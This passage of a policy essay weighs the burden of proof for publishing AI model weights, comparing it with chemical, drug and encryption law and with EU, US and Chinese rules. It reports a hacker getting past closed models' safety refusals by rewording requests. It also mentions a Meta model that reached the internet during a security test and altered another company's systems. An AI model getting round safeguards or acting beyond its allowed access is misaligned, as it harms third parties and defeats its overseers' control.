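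It is harder to tell how much of the attackers' gain comes from open weights. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes an unsophisticated hacker in Addis Ababa who used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models together flagged only ten policy violations, and the hacker got past each one by rewording the request. Uren concludes that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle".

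If closed models' safeguards are this weak, publishing weights adds less harm, but developers seem to have strengthened those safeguards since. The Next Web reported that the newer Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive tasks. GLM-5.2's lack of refusals had also made it useful to Hugging Face.

Criminals may not need new tools yet. In September, Sanabria (2026) wrote in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that attacks using previously unknown flaws had not increased. His best guess was that criminals still profited enough from flaws that were several years old.

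Some people called October's wave of critical vulnerability disclosures "Black October". Early that month, Lambert had argued that little had visibly changed since the release of GLM-5.3. On October 30, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described the wave as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models started to materialise, but also wrote that reports of strained emergency responders seemed like a sign of the system working. A surge of disclosures is a surge of reported flaws, not of attacks, though it does put anyone who patches slowly in more danger.

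Cyberattacks could also do much worse damage than they have so far. Saxe recalled a Russian attack that cut power to a couple of hundred thousand Ukrainians for four hours, until operators switched to manual control. He asked what would happen if an invader did this in a hundred places at once, and suggested that a government might spend up to a billion dollars training an open model for such attacks. A government with that much money might be able to build its own model without open weights, so their release probably makes more difference to weaker states and armed groups, which Saxe thought might gain the most.

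### Attack and defence in biology

In his July statement Amodei argued that biology might favour attackers much more strongly. A sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did under Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and distribute Covid vaccines.

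A software company can patch millions of computers overnight, but nobody can do that for people's immune systems. Defenders and attackers in cybersecurity also often need the same skill of finding flaws in a program. A model that explains how to make a virus spread more easily helps an attacker much more than a health ministry, which needs factories, clinical trials and nurses. Vaccine researchers who need that knowledge could use a closed model under supervision.

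The evidence that models could give such help is indirect. In a January study quoted in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies judged that models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices develop and acquire biological weapons. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it used for comparison. Neither finding shows that a novice could complete the laboratory work.

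Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, replied to arguments like Amodei's. He expected that by the time an open model could help terrorists build a biological weapon, governments and companies would have far stronger closed models. Those models would probably detect the plot, and if they did not, they could help limit the damage. Kokotajlo said he was not confident about this.

The essay that quotes him objects that his plan seems to require monitoring users of open models worldwide, which no country could arrange alone any time soon. A stronger model might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it. The reply also depends on closed models being far ahead of open ones, but they are currently only months ahead.

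A better reply to Amodei is that some defences, such as DNA screening and mask stockpiles, can be ready before anyone knows which pathogen is coming. This is a good reason to reconsider the default once those defences exist, but not to publish a dangerous model before then.

### When someone else publishes a few months later

All these harms are smaller if a similar model is about to become public anyway. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open models trailed the frontier in hacking by four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, and Epoch AI estimated in May that open models trailed by an average of four months in general ability.

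The measured lag of open models depends partly on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on benchmarks with private data. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the larger figure may be more accurate for new tasks.

These figures suggest how long a leading closed developer would make a difference by withholding its weights. A developer in the middle of the field might have open rivals only weeks behind.

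Suppose a release would bring a benefit of 10 and, if the model is dangerous, a harm of 1,000, both spread evenly over two years. If a rival will publish an equally capable model in six months, withholding loses a quarter of the benefit, 2.5, and avoids a quarter of the harm, 250. The rival's release makes the decision less important, but it doesn't make publication more attractive, because the break-even probability of danger is still 1%.

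The break-even probability changes only if the delay affects harm and benefit differently.

| Share of the harm that a six-month delay avoids | Harm avoided | Benefit lost | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| 25% | 250 | 2.5 | 1% |
| 60% | 600 | 2.5 | about 0.4% |

Defenders who use the six months to repair important software might avoid far more than a quarter of the harm. If they do nothing, the same attack may happen six months later. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in a month, so a short delay can help a lot in cybersecurity. Six months is too short for a vaccine programme, though it might be enough to tighten DNA screening. This is a problem for supporters of precaution, because a developer that acts alone in withholding a model may achieve least in biology, where the case for withholding is strongest.

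The developer usually does not know what its rivals will do. If four rivals each have an independent 30% chance of publishing soon, there is a 76% chance that at least one will, so each company may conclude that holding back is nearly pointless. Each also has a private incentive to release, because a company that waits loses customers and prestige even if the public gets a similar model from a rival. Only an agreement that covers all the companies would solve this, which is one reason Amodei wants testing to be global.

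### Different burdens for hacking and biology

One default is unlikely to suit every case. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same models as attackers, many repairs take weeks, and victims could recover from the damage done by most attacks so far. If a model trails the best closed models by several months, and defenders have had those months to prepare, it is reasonable to let the developer publish it unless someone shows serious danger. But the developer should have to show that publication is safe if the model would be the first to reach a new level of hacking ability, because defenders would have had no such time to prepare.

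In biology, the worst harm is much larger, defence is slower, and supervised access could provide much of the benefit. A developer whose model might approach expert skill in biology should have to show, before releasing the weights, that even a modified version stays below a limit set in advance.

One set of weights contains both kinds of skill, so a model that fails the biological test would stay closed even if its hacking skills would be very useful to defenders. Its developer could try again after filtering dangerous biology out of the training data.

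## How law has assigned the burden, for other technologies and for AI

Laws often assign the burden of proof differently for different dangers. An American drug company has to prove that a new drug is safe before selling it. For decades, the US government had to prove that an industrial chemical was dangerous before restricting it. Both laws have long records, as does the dispute over publishing encryption software. The newer rules on AI include elements of all three.

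### When the regulator must prove the danger

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), a company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Chemicals already on sale could stay on the market without testing. There were about 62,000 of these when the EPA began its reviews in 1979, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. To restrict one of them, the EPA had to show an "unreasonable risk" and then choose the least burdensome rule that would control it.

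The EPA could make a company test a chemical only after showing that existing data were insufficient, and that either the chemical might be dangerous or exposure to it was substantial. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, called this a Catch-22, because the agency needed evidence of a possible risk before it could demand evidence about the risk. In 32 years the EPA required tests of only about 200 chemicals.

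The EPA made asbestos its test case because scientists had widely agreed by the 1960s that it caused cancer. In 1989, after ten years of work, the agency issued a rule phasing out almost all uses. It estimated that the rule would cost $450 million to $800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 if lives saved later counted for less. On the lower count, that is about $3 million to $5 million per life. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court threw the rule out.

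In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit accepted that asbestos was toxic but held that the EPA should have started with the mildest option and worked upwards, estimating the costs and benefits of each. The agency had compared a near-total ban only with no further regulation. It had also refused to consider the dangers of the materials that would replace asbestos, some of which also cause cancer. And it had quantified only the lives saved by 2000, which made parts of the ban look extremely expensive. Banning asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives in that period, at $43 million to $76 million each.

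Ben Brooks's test for restricting open models also requires the least burdensome measure. If courts applied it as strictly as the Fifth Circuit applied the chemical law, a regulator would have to estimate separately what DNA screening, faster software repairs and every other alternative could achieve. The EPA did not manage this for asbestos, even with over a hundred studies and many deaths to count. A regulator would have much less evidence about a model that nobody outside the developer has used.

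Rothschild (2023) recounts in *Unreasonable Risk* that after 1991 the EPA never again used its power under the 1976 law to ban a chemical already on the market. As of 2009, GAO counted only five existing chemicals that the EPA had regulated as unreasonable risks since 1976.

Rothschild, who went through the EPA's internal records, thinks the burden of proof was only one of several causes and that the usual story is wrong. Much of the ten-year delay came from the White House budget office, which the asbestos industry had lobbied. The EPA then left out risks to the general population and some known diseases, and refused to put a monetary value on the lives it did count. Rothschild argues that a fuller analysis, using information the agency already had, would have justified the ban.

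If she is right, the EPA could have met its burden but didn't. That is somewhat reassuring for people who want governments to prove their case before restricting weights. But it also means that a presumption in favour of the seller can survive very strong evidence of harm if the officials who must present that evidence do it badly or their superiors obstruct them.

### Moving the burden

Congress amended the law in 2016. The EPA now decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering costs, and weighs them only when choosing how to address the risk. It no longer has to choose the least burdensome rule. It also can't leave old chemicals alone anymore. *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* describes a process for selecting, evaluating and regulating them that the EPA must complete within seven years for each chemical.

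The burden of proving an unreasonable risk stayed with the EPA. The agency issued a new asbestos rule in 2024, 33 years after losing the first one, and companies challenged it in the same appeals court. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*, the court had not ruled by mid-2026.

The EU had already gone much further with a 2007 law known as REACH, whose slogan is "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports more than a tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data, whether the substance is new or old. If regulators list the substance as of very high concern and require authorisation, the company must show that it can adequately control the risk. According to GAO, a company that cannot show this can still get permission if the social and economic benefits of a particular use outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

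Companies had registered more than 20,000 substances by the last main deadline in 2018, and by 2022 the EU had put 59 on the list of substances that require authorisation. That figure is not quite comparable with the American five, because authorisation still allows some uses. In 2003 the European Commission had estimated that the system would cost the chemical industry and its customers €2.8 billion to €5.2 billion in total. That is at most about €260,000 per registered substance. REACH produced far more data than TSCA did, but German authorities later found that many companies had filed incomplete dossiers, which suggests that somebody has to check the evidence companies are required to supply.

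The second route to authorisation would suit open weights fairly well. A developer that could not prove its model safe could still ask to publish it by showing that the benefits outweigh the risk and that people could not get those benefits through an API. This would give developers a reason to collect evidence about benefits.

Chemicals are a poor guide to weights in other respects. Asbestos harms people who use it as intended, and researchers can count the cases, whereas the most feared harms from open weights come from misuse, perhaps in a single incident. A late ban on a chemical still does some good because factories stop making it, but a late ban on a set of weights leaves every existing copy as useful as before. The American practice of leaving products on sale during decades of argument would therefore be riskier for weights than it was for most chemicals.

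### When the seller must prove safety

In 1937 more than 100 people in the US died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that its maker had dissolved in a poisonous liquid. A 1938 law then put the burden of proof on drug companies, requiring them to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. But the default still favoured the sale, because a company could normally go ahead if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took no action within 60 days.

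In September 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the review period. While she was waiting, a report from Britain suggested that the drug damaged nerves. Late in 1961 doctors abroad discovered that it also caused severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, thousands of them in West Germany, but fewer than 20 known cases were in the US.

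When Kelsey first refused the application to sell thalidomide, nobody knew about the birth defects that her refusal would prevent. Putting the burden on the seller can prevent unknown harms because time spent answering one doubt can bring another danger to light. Lists of specific dangers lack this advantage. But the decisive evidence came from countries that had allowed thalidomide, and if every country had waited, the birth defects might have stayed unknown for longer. Americans can also download a model released in China, which they couldn't do with thalidomide sold in Germany.

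In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a new drug; it was no longer enough that the FDA hadn't objected. Companies also had to prove with controlled studies that the drug worked. The FDA then reviewed the drugs it had let through on safety alone since 1938, and found more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective. Patients had been paying for these drugs and accepting their side effects without getting the intended benefit.

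The stricter rule also kept useful drugs from patients. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half since the change, and judged that the losses exceeded the gains. Critics replied that the number was already falling before 1962 and also fell in Britain. It is hard to say how many of the missing drugs would have helped anyone.

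Better evidence on delay comes from 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to review drugs faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even when they blamed faster approval for all the harm from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons, the loss was at most about 56,000 years. On these figures, the FDA had been too slow. But companies still had to prove safety and effectiveness after 1992, so this evidence supports deciding quickly and paying for enough reviewers, not moving the burden to the government.

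A drug trial tests roughly what patients will take. For weights, the closest equivalent is a worst-case test, which covers only the modifications that the testers thought of and had the resources to try. Drug trials also leave uncertainty about rare side effects. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. The FDA can accept this because doctors keep reporting problems after approval and a company can withdraw a drug. A regulator of open weights would have no such fallback, so it would need stronger evidence before release to give the same overall protection.

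Drug law also requires proof of benefit, which hardly anyone asks of AI developers. A company can't sell a drug that does nothing, even if it's harmless. Few people would want a government to decide whether a small open model was useful enough to release, but if a model carried a serious risk, it would be reasonable to ask its developer what benefit justified that risk.

### Publishing code: the Bernstein case

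In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export strong encryption software, and treated posting it on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program named Snuffle. He wanted to publish its source code (the version that programmers write and read) and a paper describing it. The State Department refused permission for both, and he sued.

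Bernstein won in August 1997, when a district judge held that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The judge then suspended her order during the appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. So the default was still against publication for nearly two years after he won.

The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the ruling in May 1999 and treated the export rules as a licensing scheme for publication. According to LexPlug's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, the reason was procedure as much as free speech, because officials had boundless discretion and the rules guaranteed neither a prompt decision nor review by a court. The Supreme Court had set out such safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, which held that a censor who wants to stop a film must go to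 court quickly and carry the burden of proof.

Supporters of open weights often sum up their argument as "code is speech". Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that the Ninth Circuit opinion supporting this view, in Bernstein's case, has no legal force. The court withdrew it to rehear the case before more judges, and the government let Bernstein publish before they could rule. Other courts have still adopted much of the opinion's reasoning.

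Rozenshtein thinks that reasoning does not extend to weights. The judges protected source code because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other, and they declined to rule on object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. Weights are much more like object code, because even a skilled engineer could not tell what a model does from its billions of weights without running it or analysing it by computer. Nor are weights speech just because someone could learn from them. Rozenshtein cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who observed that handing over a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that this does not make the padlock speech.

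One argument on the other side is that some researchers study weights directly to find out how models work, much as they would study scientific data. Rozenshtein answers that weights might count as data, but people mainly use them to make a computer do something. He allows for exceptions, such as someone who posts weights to protest AI regulation, but thinks the government could still win that case if its interest was important enough and it restricted no more speech than necessary. In 2001, for example, another appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it.

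Other lawyers have reached similar conclusions about particular laws. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the free-speech case against SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill from 2024, "quite weak", though its contributors disagreed about whether the bill was good policy. No court has settled whether the First Amendment protects model weights. If one gave them full protection, the precautionary position would be very hard to write into American law. The procedural half of *Bernstein* is easier to apply to weights, and Vagle's proposal for licensing them does so.

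The encryption fight is less useful for judging the danger of publishing model weights. Encryption mostly protects the people who use it, and the government objected that it could no longer read their messages. A model that writes working exploits can protect its user's computer or break into someone else's. The lack of visible damage from publishing Snuffle is therefore weak evidence about publishing weights.

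### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a narrow exemption for open models. A developer qualifies if it publishes the weights, along with information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. It then does not have to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not involve a finding that open models are safe.

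The Act's main safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", and developers of those models lose the exemption. They must test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties are the same whether the weights are open or closed.

The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. A common way to estimate this number is to multiply the number of parameters active at each step by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. For example, a hypothetical model with 40 billion active parameters would need about 7 × 10^24 operations to train on 30 trillion tokens, which is below the threshold, and about 1.2 × 10^25 to train on 50 trillion, which is above it.

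A developer whose model is above the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may try to rebut the presumption with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception. If the Commission is not persuaded, the duties still apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, perhaps after a warning from its scientific panel, but then the burden of proof is on the Commission.

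This is a sensible way to use a crude measure, because anyone can check roughly how much computing power a developer used, and the developer knows best why its model might be an exception. But computing power is a poor guide to specific skills. GLM-5.3 became far better at hacking than its predecessor entirely through later training on the same base model. A small, specialised model could be dangerous in biology while staying well under the threshold, and the Commission would have to notice it before it could act.

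The presumption also has limited effect. A developer that fails to rebut it has more duties but does not need permission to publish the weights. The Act requires the developer to reduce systemic risks but does not specify how low they must be, or what happens if the developer's tests are inconclusive. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and demand that they restrict or withdraw a model, but that demand would come too late if the weights were already published.

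A voluntary code of practice, which helps developers comply with the Act, fills part of this gap. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to release a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, so they should wait if they are still in doubt. However, they define "acceptable" themselves. *Beyond the Binary* adds that, because open models are hard to monitor after release, the code encourages their developers to concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning users about risks. Mistral reportedly committed to the code, but Meta refused to sign it.

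### Review and bills in the United States

The US has no comparable law. The Trump administration's review of new models is formally voluntary, though MacCarthy thinks any company that refuses faces the threat of export controls. The review apparently excludes open-weight models, so their developers bear no burden of proof.

MacCarthy illustrates the oddity with two Meta models. Muse Spark 1.1, which is closed, reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. In August Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. He sees no reason to spare 1.2 the scrutiny due to 1.1 merely because Meta planned to release its weights. He would ban models that fail a review and enforce the ban through hosting sites and cloud companies, which he thinks would keep most ordinary users from getting the banned models. He does not say what should happen to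 a model that neither clearly passes nor clearly fails.

The administration has been much less patient with closed models. In June it ordered Anthropic by letter to keep foreigners off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards, as *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) recounts. The burden was thus on Anthropic to get the restriction lifted. American export rules, however, generally exclude published information. As a result, the government asks more of developers who keep control over their models than of those who give it up.

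Some proposals would reverse this by applying the precautionary position through a licence. A regulator would license open release only for models it had classed as low-risk, and developers could offer more dangerous ones only under controlled access, if at all. The US already licenses aircraft designs and nuclear reactors, but an aircraft regulator can use decades of crash investigations to judge what counts as low risk. Without a definition of low risk that testers can apply, licensing decisions would depend on how cautious the official in charge was.

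A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress takes nearly the opposite approach. Politico published it in October 2026, and The Next Web summarised it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence to test models. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

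It is hard to prove that a harm is "imminent." Suppose a model has a 5% chance of leading to a catastrophe within two years. In the earlier example, where the possible harm is 100 times the benefit, release stops being worthwhile at a probability of 1%, so this risk is five times the threshold. A judge could easily accept the estimate and still find that nothing was imminent. A government lawyer would probably need evidence that a particular group was about to use the model, and no such evidence can exist before release. For open weights, the standard is therefore close to a presumption of openness that nobody can overcome in time. It makes more sense for a closed model, which a court can order offline once a threat appears.

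The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite this wording, which it called "not precise enough". A weak federal test does more damage when the federal decision also stops states from acting. In chemical law, for example, Democrats agreed, in order to get the 2016 amendment passed, that states may not restrict a chemical if the EPA finds that it poses no unreasonable risk. Rothschild argues that the first Trump administration then used narrow evaluations to reach such findings.

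Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). It has not become law. No test result would help the developer of a system with one of the listed traits, so the bill does not really set a burden of proof for safety. The dispute would be over whether a given model has the trait. If prosecutors had to prove that in a criminal trial, they would face the highest standard of proof, which could make the bill hard to enforce in borderline cases despite its apparent strictness.

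### Openness and security in China

Webster observes that the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights, so it evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. The government also gains from open models, which have spread Chinese technology around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and undercut the prices of American rivals.

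Some readers took Xi Jinping's July speech as a promise that this would continue. Webster disagrees, because Xi also stressed security and took the phrase "open source and openness" from a 2017 plan that predates today's language models. China's main generative AI regulation likewise commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". It covers open and closed models, but *Beyond the Binary* found that it deals mostly with matters such as content, intellectual property and users' rights.

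Giving the two aims equal emphasis leaves developers without guidance when they conflict. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to restrict open models, because it already watches the internet closely and the strongest models need expensive hardware. He finds hacking a more plausible reason for restrictions, if models began to threaten Chinese interests. But the government has not published a threshold for restricting models, or said whether a company must satisfy officials before a release or only avoid alarming them. Chinese developers currently publish their models, but officials can change that at any time.

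### Rules that leave the default unstated

| Rule or proposal | Who must prove what | What happens to the weights if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, above the computing threshold | The developer, that its model is an exception | Not stated; extra duties apply |
| EU code of practice, for signatories | The developer, that risks are acceptable by its own criteria | They stay closed |
| US voluntary review | Nobody, for open models | The developer may publish |
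| Licences for low-risk models only | The developer, that the risk is low | They stay closed |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | The government, that catastrophe is imminent | The developer may publish |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Probably the government, that the model has a listed trait | Not clear |
| China's current policy | Not stated | Not stated; developers have published so far |

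When a rule doesn't set a default, the developer usually decides whether to release the weights, since most legal systems let people do what no law forbids. An unstated default is therefore, in practice, a presumption of openness that no legislature has had to defend. It also gives developers less security than it appears to. A Chinese company that publishes a model today has no assurance that it can publish the next one, and a European company can spend months on tests without knowing which result would count against it.

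Even a clear rule may not settle what happens while a decision is pending. Asbestos stayed on sale during the ten years the EPA spent writing its rule, and Snuffle stayed unpublished while the government appealed. For weights, what is allowed in the interim could determine the outcome. If a government needs 60 days to get a hearing under a law like Anthropic's draft, and the developer can publish on the first day, winning the case may achieve almost nothing.

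A legislature could deal with both problems in a sentence or two. It could require the weights to stay closed for 90 days after the developer hands over its test results, then let the developer publish them unless a court had extended the period. This would presume openness but leave time for a challenge, much like the drug law of 1938. A more cautious legislature could use the same procedure but keep the weights closed until a regulator approved them, as Congress did for drugs in 1962.
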